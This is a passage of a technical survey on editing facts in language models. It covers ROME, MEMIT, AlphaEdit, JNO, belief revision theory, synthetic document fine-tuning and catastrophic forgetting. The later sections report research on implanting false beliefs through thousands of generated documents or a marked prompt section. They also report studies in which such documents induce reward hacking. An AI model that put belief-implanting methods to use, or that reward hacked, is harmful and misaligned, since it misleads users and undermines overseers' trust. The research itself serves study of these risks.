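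*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly, while MEMIT balances storing it against preserving old facts. For a single new fact, MEMIT's formula simplifies to the forecasters' gain with an error variance of 1. MEMIT uses the same variance for every fact in a batch, so a specialist's ruling and a stray user edit count equally. Someone also has to settle disagreements beforehand, because a MEMIT batch, by definition, can't contain two different answers for the same subject and relation.

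MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first changes the lowest layer to close one sixth of the gap, then recalculates the keys for the next layer, changes that layer to close one fifth of the remaining gap, and continues upwards.

After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with real facts using MEMIT, the model answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly and 89.7% of their paraphrases. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, the figures were 21.0% and 19.6%. With MEMIT, accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%, but this is weak evidence of locality because those facts were chosen at random rather than for their closeness to the edited ones.

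Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the balance with strict protection. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions that these keys don't use. A table P then projects each edit onto those directions, which removes every part of the change that could affect a protected key. The result is

Δ = E K₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits. For any protected key k, Δk = 0. In practice the protection is approximate, because real keys use nearly every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit ignores directions that the sample uses very little (those with an eigenvalue below 0.01).

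Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to Llama 3. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edits, while MEMIT succeeded on 65.7%, because long runs of edits can make a model collapse. The model also got more neighbouring facts right after AlphaEdit (67.9%) than after MEMIT (51.6%). But the unedited model got 89.5% right, so accuracy on these facts still fell by 21.6 percentage points with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's proof covers the keys on its protected list, which may not include the neighbouring facts in the test.

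Protecting one output can also make another worse. If the airline protects the exchange window in the two-number example, Δ has to be zero at (0.8, 0.6) and −16 at (1, 0). Without the AlphaEdit term that keeps changes small, the only Δ that meets both conditions is (−16, 21.3). The exchange window stays at 30, but the output for day 20 rises from 10 to 31.3, which is further from a refusal than before.

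If the airline protects the day-20 decision instead, no edit can correct it, because Δk = 0 holds whether or not the answer at k should change. AlphaEdit calculates P once and uses it for all later edits, so the protected list can't depend on what a particular edit implies. A random sample of Wikipedia facts might well include Messi's birthplace. Since his team has the same key, strictly protecting the birthplace would also block the edit to his team.

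### Tests of propagation

Papers on model editing use "ripple effect" in conflicting ways. Cohen and colleagues use it for the changes an edit should cause, *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for unintended changes, and Huang and colleagues use it for both. A method that "reduces ripple effects" could therefore be better or worse at correcting implied facts. Calling the wanted changes "propagation" and the unwanted ones "spillover" avoids this ambiguity.

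Cohen and colleagues turned their definition into a benchmark called RippleEdits. Huang and colleagues applied 839 of its edits, about popular subjects, to Llama 3. They scored each method on the edited fact itself, three kinds of propagation, and two kinds of preservation. Higher preservation scores mean less spillover.

| Method | Edited fact | Propagation | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8, 37.3, 58.2 | 36.1, 36.1 |
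| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3, 38.9, 61.1 | 43.5, 37.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5, 43.2, 62.6 | 55.7, 41.4 |

All three methods nearly always installed the requested fact but often failed to correct what followed from it. Huang and colleagues also gave every method a list of neighbouring facts to edit, so a method given only the requested fact might have corrected fewer of its consequences. In their separate measurements on GPT-J, AlphaEdit changed 66.8% of the facts that should have changed, but it also made 71.2% of the facts it should have preserved wrong, the highest share among the five methods.

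MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, uses multi-hop questions, whose answers depend on a chain of facts. For example, if an edit changes who the U.S. president is, the answer to "Who is the spouse of the U.S. President?" should change too. One part of the benchmark, MQuAKE-T, is based on real changes.

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, automated the writing of such questions. Their program looks up the subjects of an edit in DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and searches the results for rules that usually hold. A language model then turns the rules into questions. If an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, one of the questions is what nationality her husband has, because spouses in the database tend to share a citizenship.

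Researchers tested three editing methods on versions of GPT-2, using 831 questions from the MLaKE benchmark and 961 from MQuAKE-T. They scored answers with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one, from 0 to 100. Constrained fine-tuning, which trains on the new fact while limiting how far each weight can move, had the largest drop in score between the edited facts and the facts they imply. With GPT-2 Large on MLaKE, its score fell from 24.6 on the edited facts to 0.5 on the implied ones. ROME, another of the methods, fell from 10.2 to 6.1 on the same model.

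These numbers are hard to interpret because the scores on the edited facts are so low that many of the edits may not have worked. A third method, Knowledge Neurons, scored 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on the implied ones. An edit that hardly worked can't have propagated far, so the model probably knew some of the "implied" answers already. For example, one of the sample questions asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, which a model can answer without any edit. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues instead credit Knowledge Neurons with better generalisation.

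The rules are also generalizations that can have exceptions. Hobson could become Australian while her husband remained British, so a model that doesn't change his nationality hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The refund decision on day 20 is a clearer test because it follows from the new window by arithmetic.

### Old facts that survive an edit

An edit may fail to propagate because the old fact is still in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for old facts in models edited with ROME and MEMIT. One edit, for example, replaced radium with krypton as the element Marie Curie discovered.

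Anyone who has the original weights can undo an edit by subtracting Δ. Holmov and colleagues tried to restore the old answers without the original weights. They trained a single mask, which sets certain weights in the edited layer to zero, on 3,000 edits. They then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training.

The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer. It made the old answer more likely than the new one again for 68% to 82% of the unseen edits, depending on the method and the model. By a stricter measure, the model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases. A single mask could hardly contain the old answers to 1,700 questions it was not trained on, so that information must have survived elsewhere in the model.

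Holmov and colleagues traced the effect to attention. In GPT-2 XL, the signal from the edited layer towards the answer was about 35 times as strong after a ROME edit as before. Later attention components picked up this signal, while later feed-forward components still processed the original fact much as before. Applying the mask during editing cut ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%, which suggests that edits depend on the weights the mask removes.

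They argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress an old fact rather than overwrite it, and that this explains why edits don't propagate. The first claim has good support in the three models they tested, the largest of which has 7 billion weights. The second is an inference, because the mask experiments measure only the edited fact, not the facts that depend on it. Key similarity could also be part of the explanation. An answer that depends on the old fact will stay the same if the model retrieves that fact by a route the edit doesn't affect.

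An edit of this kind would leave the airline's 30-day window in the assistant, where unusual wording or a later change to the weights might bring it back. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that a rank-one change also leaves a pattern in the weights that an investigator can use to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact that changed. That would help an auditor check whether someone has altered a released model.

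### Predicting spillover

If an edit spills over to facts with similar internal representations, a developer should be able to predict the spillover before making the edit. Baser and colleagues tested this with a measure called CLaRE. For each fact, it takes the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, in the last layer that causal tracing identifies. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the states for two facts. The model has to process each fact only once, and only up to that layer.

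They collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects and chose 1,000 pairs for each of three models. In each pair, they edited one fact and measured how much the model's output changed for the other. They repeated this with five editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The rank correlation between CLaRE's similarity and the size of the change was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that similarity ranked the pairs perfectly. An earlier measure, which compares how training on each fact would change the weights, had correlations of 0.31 to 0.69.

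This is good evidence that edits spread by similarity, but the correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would do on a random set of facts. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes, which makes them easier to rank. CLaRE also can't distinguish propagation from spillover, because it predicts how large a change will be, not whether the change is wanted.

CLaRE could still help a developer decide what to test. Facts can have similar representations even when their topics are unrelated, and Baser and colleagues give the example of a political edit that alters an answer about music. The airline could compare the refund window with every question in its records and check the most similar ones after an edit. This would probably find the exchange window, and it might also find questions no employee would have thought of.

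### Planning neighbouring facts together

Huang and colleagues propose Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), a method that plans an edit and its consequences together. They first compared edits with different degrees of key similarity. Spillover rose as the edited key came closer to the keys of facts that should stay the same. Propagation was highest at moderate similarity and could fall when the keys were very close but the facts needed different answers. These patterns are correlations, because the researchers didn't vary the similarity themselves.

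For each edit, JNO starts from two lists: related facts that should change and nearby facts that should not. It then chooses new values for the edited fact and all the related facts at once, by minimising the sum of three costs:

- The first cost is high if a value doesn't produce its intended answer.
- The second grows with the distance between each new value and the old one, and counts for more when the key is close to that of a protected fact.
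- The third grows when two facts with similar keys get very different values.

The third cost is there because giving similar keys very different values takes a large Δ, which disturbs other answers.

Before changing any weights, JNO checks whether the planned values produce the right answers, and it rejects the edit if too many fail. It applies the remaining edits with AlphaEdit's projection.

On Llama 3, JNO scored 72.1, 58.2 and 73.3 on the three kinds of propagation and 72.4 and 63.8 on preservation, well above AlphaEdit on all five. It installed slightly fewer of the requested facts, 96.2% against 99.2%, partly because it rejected 3.7% of the edits. JNO still beat AlphaEdit on all five scores when it had to apply every edit, so rejecting difficult edits doesn't explain the whole gain. Removing the second cost term lowered the preservation scores by 16 and 19 points, and removing the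 third lowered each propagation score by about 11 points.

JNO improves propagation largely because it receives a list of facts to change, which ROME lacks. The list comes from logical rules and a step-by-step prompt, which are separate from the weights JNO edits. Huang and colleagues checked a sample of these lists for RippleEdits and found that 95.1% of the facts marked for change were marked correctly. This check doesn't measure how many implied facts the lists left out. If the airline's list contained the refusal on day 20 but not the form letter's "a month to change your mind", JNO's edit would not target the letter.

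## Changing a belief together with what follows from it

JNO can correct the consequences of an edit only if somebody lists them first. Deciding what belongs on the list is an old problem in philosophy and logic, called belief revision. A language model's "belief" usually means only that the model answers and acts as though a statement were true.

### Why logic alone can't choose a repair

The dominant theory is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it represents beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that already includes everything that follows from them. K can change in three ways:

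- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, explains revision as removing the sentences that conflict with the new belief, then adding that belief. The formula is K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p".

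The removal is the hard part. Suppose an airline employee believes three things about a ticket:

- The customer bought it 20 days ago.
- It is a standard fare.
- Standard fares are refundable for 30 days.

It follows that the ticket is refundable, but the employee then learns that it isn't. At least one of the three sentences must be wrong. Dropping any one of them makes the beliefs consistent again, so logic alone doesn't determine whether to drop the date, the fare or the rule.

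AGM leaves the choice to a selection function, which takes the largest subsets of K that don't imply the unwanted sentence and picks the best ones. AGM then keeps only the sentences that all the chosen subsets share. Counting just the three sentences above, each of the largest subsets lacks one sentence. If the function picks only the subset without the rule, the employee keeps the date and the fare. If the subset without the rule and the subset without the fare tie for best, the employee keeps only the date.

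Gärdenfors proposed choosing which beliefs to give up by their entrenchment, a ranking of how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. The least entrenched beliefs are given up first, so a law of nature is normally kept over a single observation. In the ticket example, this would favour keeping the refund rule, which covers thousands of tickets, over the belief about one customer's fare. But if the airline has just shortened the refund window, the rule is what should change. The ranking therefore has to draw on knowledge about the airline, but AGM takes the ranking as given.

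Some of AGM's other assumptions fit a deployed model badly. In AGM, revision always accepts the new sentence, so a system would have to accept a mistaken user rating just as it would a company rule. Later theories let a system reject some inputs. AGM also doesn't explicitly represent time. Logicians distinguish revising a mistaken belief from updating beliefs because the world has changed. The new refund window needs an update, since last year's tickets keep the old window.

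The most disputed AGM postulate, Recovery, requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything lost in the removal. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. The book turns out to be a novel, so the reader stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then confirms that she had a child, and Recovery restores the belief that she had both a son and a daughter, although the source mentioned neither. Similarly, if the airline abolished refunds and later announced that it would offer them again, Recovery would restore the 30-day window.

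No person or model believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore interpreted a belief set as everything someone is committed to believing. In his terms, an assistant that states a 14-day refund window is committed to refusing a refund on day 20, even if it grants one.

### Degrees of belief

AGM treats a belief as something one either has or lacks. Bayesian theories give each possibility a probability and change it when evidence arrives:

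P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and P(h | e) is the probability of h given e. Suppose the employee sees a colleague refuse the refund. Beforehand, the employee thought there was a 1% chance that the purchase date was wrong, a 4% chance that the fare was wrong, a 5% chance that the rule had changed, and a 90% chance that the request was valid. If staff never refuse a valid request, the refusal rules out the last case, and the other three rise to 10%, 40% and 50%. If staff wrongly refuse 2% of valid requests, the probability that the rule has changed is 0.05/(0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90), or about 42%.

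By the same calculation, the chance that another standard ticket is refundable after 20 days falls from 95% to 58%, because it depends on the same rule. The employee's beliefs about baggage don't change. The forecasters' gain also updates related beliefs together, for errors that follow a bell curve. Both calculations need prior probabilities and a record of which beliefs depend on which, and a language model has no such record that a developer could look up.

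### Objections to the idea of an edit

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) apply these theories to language models and list 12 open problems. Several concern what an edit should do. For example, if a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed way to decide which is most likely. The right conclusion also depends on the model's other beliefs, and editing tests hadn't examined this dependence. An instruction to make the model believe that the Space Needle is in London comes without a source, so nothing indicates whether the model should accept or resist it.

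These updates are also hard to test. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. Some datasets contain claims too vague to be true or false, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck". Most tests also change true answers into false ones. Developers usually want to correct false answers, which earlier research found harder than planting falsehoods.

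The most basic objections are about whether a language model has beliefs to edit. A model trained on many authors may imitate a different person in each context, and an edit doesn't specify whose belief to change. Training to predict the next word also doesn't require a model to revise what it learned earlier, so a few more steps of that training may not produce anything like revision. The degree of belief is ambiguous too. A model can give the answer "14 days" a probability of 80%, or it can give a probability near 100% to the sentence "14 days, I am 80% sure", and an edit to one may not affect the other.

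### An experiment with known answers

To avoid the labelling problem, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right probabilities. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote them as simple sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Five kinds of fact influenced five others, so that a person's place of education, for instance, affected their likely occupation. Each fact appeared in ten sentences, up to four of which could be wrong, and further sentences used "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". The corpus contained 204 million tokens.

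They trained a new model with 83 million weights on this corpus until it had memorised over 90% of the facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. For a basic fact, such as a place of education, it adds one to the number of times each answer appears and divides by the total. For an occupation, it averages over the places where the person might have studied:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

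Suppose an edit raises the model's probability that someone attended an architecture school to 0.95. If 70% of the school's students become architects, compared with 2% of other people, the model's probability that this person is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.67.

Hase and colleagues made 5,000 test edits with a rank-one form of fine-tuning very similar to ROME. The table covers only the edits that should have changed a dependent fact. It shows accuracy against the old answers before each edit and against the new answers afterwards.

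| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |

The edits didn't affect other subjects, but they also hardly affected the facts that depend on the edited ones. On those dependent facts, the average gap between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones grew from 0.34 to 0.59. The model also failed to link an edited fact to the sentence saying that fact is true. But its answers to logically related sentences were inconsistent before the edits too, so editing doesn't explain all of the inconsistency.

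The 1% also depends on a debatable standard. The Bayesian model assumes that occupation depends only on education, so it ignores sentences that directly state a person's occupation. In one example, the writer Grace Stone Coates gets a new university, and her most likely occupation should then change from Hollywood producer to politician. Someone who had repeatedly read that she was a producer might sensibly keep that belief. The standard is correct for the artificial world, but the language model was not given the rules of that world. Hase and colleagues add that a larger model might do better.

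In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that such failures can occur because an edit takes effect too late in the stack of layers for the next step of reasoning to use it. Making the edit redundantly raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it, but somewhat reduced locality and fluency.

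*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports a related fault in ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models correctly answered only about 30% of questions in which the new fact was an intermediate step, because training had taught them to give the new name as an answer but not to use it as the subject of a further question. Models trained with a method designed to fix this did better on such questions than the original model did using facts it already knew. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic reading of the objections, since the models could reason with new facts once training stored them in a usable form.

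### Training on documents that assume the fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) takes a less direct route. Instead of training a model on one corrected sentence, developers generate thousands of texts from a world in which the correction is already true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did it as follows:

1. They wrote a description of that world, several paragraphs long, with background and likely consequences.
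2. A language model proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then specific ideas for each type. It wrote the documents, criticised them and revised them.
3. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. A short marker opened each synthetic document, which made the model less likely to bring up the new fact in unrelated answers.

They implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, and some were invented but believable events from before that date. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air. The most extreme, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

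Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with the best of 20 persuasive prompts, and they measured three aspects of what they call belief depth:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in related work. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
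- Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.
- Internal representation is whether the model's hidden states for the new fact resemble those for true statements. The researchers tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the hidden states.

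AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often installing one aspect of a fact without the rest. The comparison put it at a disadvantage because it links one short subject to one short answer, so the researchers had to break each story into single sentences. Prompting worked well on related tasks, but the prompted models often abandoned the belief when challenged. SDF generalised about as well as prompting, and most of the beliefs it instilled survived being challenged. Making a reasoning model think for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, barely changed the result. Models reversed their position mid-reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

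The extreme facts took hold least well. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could also spot the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the law. On most measures, the probability the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well facts took hold.

Standard probes classified most SDF facts as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A probe may be detecting the style of synthetic text, so its ability to distinguish an implanted fact from true statements doesn't prove that the model disbelieves that fact. A new refund window resembles the facts that were easiest to implant,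 since general knowledge doesn't contradict it.

Two follow-ups suggest that these tests have limits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) as compatible with good behaviour. Later training on reward hacking still caused wider misbehaviour. A model can apparently appear to hold a belief that doesn't control how it learns from later training.

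*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used a probe to measure how strongly models still favoured a true fact after training on a false one. The more strongly they favoured the true fact, the more they misbehaved on two unrelated sets of questions, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77. If the relationship is causal, a correction that only partly replaces the old belief could make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, as well as leaving related beliefs unchanged. But the training data were deliberate falsehoods, and a true correction might not have the same effect.

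### Why many documents carry more than one edit

Training on varied documents that use a corrected fact determines more of the model's answers in other contexts than training on a single corrected sentence. For example, a complaint about a refusal on day 20, a comparison with the rival airline and a manual for new staff each use the fact differently, and training has to make all of them likely. In the two-number example, the complaint would supply the change to the day-20 output that ROME's formula left out.

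Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by changing the number of distinct prompts used to generate a fixed total of 40,000 documents. More variety made little difference on direct questions about the fact but greatly improved performance on indirect ones, where paraphrases of a single description did worst.

The model that writes the documents works out many of the implications itself, which serves a similar purpose to JNO's list of neighbouring facts. The documents may therefore have contained some of the answers to the indirect questions. But that can't explain everything, because models trained only on English documents gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Hu, Wright and colleagues changed how often a model reward hacked by training it on texts that discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces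 Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic).

Anthropic also uses the method to align its Claude models, combining synthetic documents based on the written principles it trains them to follow with example answers and reinforcement learning. It reports that all three reduced misbehaviour in tests unlike the training data.

### What it costs

Generating the 40,000 documents for one fact, about 20 million tokens, costs about $80 with the model Slocum and colleagues mostly used, or $16 with a cheaper one. Training costs extra. Models began to adopt plausible facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so the airline might need fewer. Even so, a direct edit takes seconds, while generating documents for a thousand separate corrections at $80 each would cost $80,000.

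SDF can also make a model bring up a subject where it isn't relevant. After training on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model could mention the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding web pages and the opening marker reduced this but didn't eliminate it. An airline assistant with the same problem might bring up refunds while a customer is choosing a seat.

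SDF also makes it harder to trace an answer to its source. An edit's Δ belongs to one requested fact, whereas an SDF belief comes from thousands of texts full of invented detail. One model justified a trading strategy by citing the research of Elena Marconi, a fictional scientist from its training documents. A generated memo about the refund window could likewise contain an invented reason for the change or an invented exception, which the assistant might repeat to customers. Staff are unlikely to read 40,000 documents to find such details, though they can check a one-line rule.

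The greatest risk is that SDF works almost as well for falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The warning weakened belief only in the extreme facts, although the model could recognise the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Replacing real institutions with fictional ones made no difference. Larger models believed the false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones.

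In the Bayesian example, the reliability of the colleague's refusal affected how much the employee should change their beliefs. Training on documents seems to give little weight to who made a claim. If someone based 40,000 documents on a mistaken user complaint, SDF would spread the mistake as thoroughly as it spreads a rule.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid a separate training run for each fact. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each document's fact before it in a marked part of the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any new fact placed there as its own knowledge. On simple questions about unseen facts, the original model used the fact without citing the prompt in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

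The model abandoned these beliefs under pressure more often than those from ordinary SDF. The method also worked less well for events after the model's training data ended, the category closest to a new refund window. It preserved more of the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, which training on a single false fact had damaged. But anyone who can write in that part of the prompt can insert a falsehood as easily as a correction.

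## Many updates in a row and the loss of earlier learning

A deployed model is usually corrected more than once. The airline might change its refund window in March, its baggage fees in April and its assistant's tone in May, and each update starts from weights that the earlier ones have altered. Later training can make a model lose knowledge or skills it had before. Researchers call this forgetting, or "catastrophic forgetting" when the loss is severe, and have studied it in neural networks since at least 1989.

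### Why new training overwrites old skills

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights only to fit the current examples, so it doesn't penalize changes that ruin old answers. Different answers depend on the same weights, so fitting a new one can easily ruin an old one.

Suppose two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, both equal 1. The assistant calculates the number of free checked bags as θ₁ + θ₂, which gives the right answer, 2, and the number of free rebookings as θ₁. The airline then raises free rebookings from 1 to 3. Training on the new rule moves θ₁ to 3 and leaves θ₂ at 1, since θ₂ has no effect on rebookings. The assistant now answers that four checked bags are free. Setting θ₁ to 3 and θ₂ to −1 would have made both answers right, but nothing in the training favoured that setting.

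### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). It adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after the old training.
- Fᵢ is the importance of that weight to the old task. It is the average squared slope of the old examples' log-probability as the weight changes.
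- λ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the new task.

The higher a weight's Fᵢ, the larger the penalty for moving it, and a weight with an Fᵢ of zero can move freely. The penalty has the same form as the prior term in forecasting, with F in place of B⁻¹. In experiments on image classifiers, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 old examples were enough to estimate F.

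The full version of F, the Fisher information matrix, also has an entry for every pair of weights, which shows whether a change in one can make up for a change in the other. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) explains that EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight. It leaves out the other entries because the full matrix is too large. *Continual Learning* (2020), a survey of such penalties, notes that the number of entries is the square of the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 49 quintillion entries.

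In the two-weight example, every entry of the full table is 1 (if the bag count has an error variance of 1). With λ = 2 and a squared error on rebookings, training ends in these places:

| Penalty | θ₁, θ₂ | Rebookings (should be 3) | Bags (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Diagonal | 2, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Full | 3, −1 | 3 | 2 |

The diagonal penalty treats any movement of θ₁ as harmful, even though an opposite movement of θ₂ would cancel the harm, so both answers end up wrong by one.

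Like AlphaEdit's list of protected facts, EWC's old examples can also shield a mistake, such as the 30-day refund window, from correction.

### Replay, adapters and limits on divergence

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so that a change that ruins an old answer raises the training error. It works well, but the stock of old examples grows with every update. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep old examples in a fixed-size buffer while a model learns one set of preferences after another. After each set, they add a random 20% of its examples and, once the buffer is full, drop the oldest. They also give less weight to examples the model has mastered. An example counts for a quarter of its normal weight if the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.5, and for 1% if the probability is 0.9.

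Replay can undo a correction if nobody removes examples of the old behavior from the buffer. Last year's conversations include correct refusals and correct baggage advice, but also hundreds of cases in which a customer got a refund on day 20.

A developer can remove a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and get the old model back. But while the adapter is active, it changes the model's outputs like any other update, and a single adapter that keeps learning can overwrite what it learned earlier. Giving each task its own adapter avoids this, but then something has to choose the right adapter for each question.

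A developer can also limit how far the model's outputs move from those of the previous version. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

Here p(y) is the probability the new model gives to output y, and q(y) is the old model's. D is zero when the two models agree. If the old model answered "yes" 90% of the time and the new one does so 50% of the time, D is 0.51. Training can add a multiple of D to the error as a penalty, which lets the weights move as long as the outputs stay similar. But the penalty discourages the intended correction as well as harmful changes, so a developer has to choose which prompts to apply it to.

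### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Some training methods keep a model close to its old version without a penalty for moving away from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a language model with 3 billion weights. They trained it on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them substantially. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

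To find out why, they built a small experiment that they could repeat many times. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it on digits alone, accepting any even number as the label for an even digit and any odd number for an odd digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the digit task predicted this forgetting with an R² of 0.96 (1 is a perfect fit). Changes in the weights predicted it much less well, and even a measure weighted by Fisher importance, as in EWC, reached only 0.58. For the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

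The digit task shows why reinforcement learning changes the network less than fine-tuning does. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.2 and "9" a probability of 0.2. Both "4" and "8" count as correct. Reinforcement learning samples from these answers and strengthens the correct ones, so the probabilities move towards 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8", a divergence of 0.22 from the original probabilities. A fine-tuning set that happens to label every even digit "8" moves the network towards a divergence of 1.61 for the same accuracy.

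Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers, which could explain why it forgets less. To separate the two explanations, the researchers tested four methods, with and without on-policy data (outputs from the model in training) and with and without penalties. Both on-policy methods forgot little, whether or not they penalised errors. In the digit task, fine-tuning could even do better than reinforcement learning when its labels were the correct ones closest to the network's existing answers. So forgetting depends more on the training examples than on the algorithm.

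The experiments don't explain how a larger divergence on one task damages performance on another, and nobody has confirmed the pattern in the largest models. Reinforcement learning is also of limited use for teaching new facts, because it can strengthen only answers the model already gives sometimes. If an assistant has never said "14 days", there is no such answer to reward.

### Showing the model the answer first

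Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get on-policy data without a reward. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses one model in two roles:

1. The student sees only a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, sees the question together with an expert's example answer. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer, and each alternative.
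3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Because the teacher is the same model with extra text in its context, its answers stay fairly close to the original model's. On a tool-use task, the teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the expert answers.

They tested SDFT on a model with 7 billion weights, training it separately on three skills. The table gives accuracy on the new skill, then the average over six older benchmarks, which was 65.5 before training.

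| New skill | Before | Fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2, then 53.4 | 70.2, then 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2, then 56.0 | 70.6, then 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5, then 60.2 | 40.2, then 65.4 |

When one model learned all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with SDFT, but with fine-tuning it lost each skill once it moved on to the next. Some losses don't show in the averages. After the chemistry training with SDFT, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, which would matter a lot to an airline whose assistant must follow a policy.

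The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its training data ended. On direct questions, fine-tuning got 80% of answers correct in every detail and SDFT got 89%. The gap was wider on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, where fine-tuning scored 80% and SDFT 98%. This is good evidence of propagation, though the new facts didn't have to replace any old answers.

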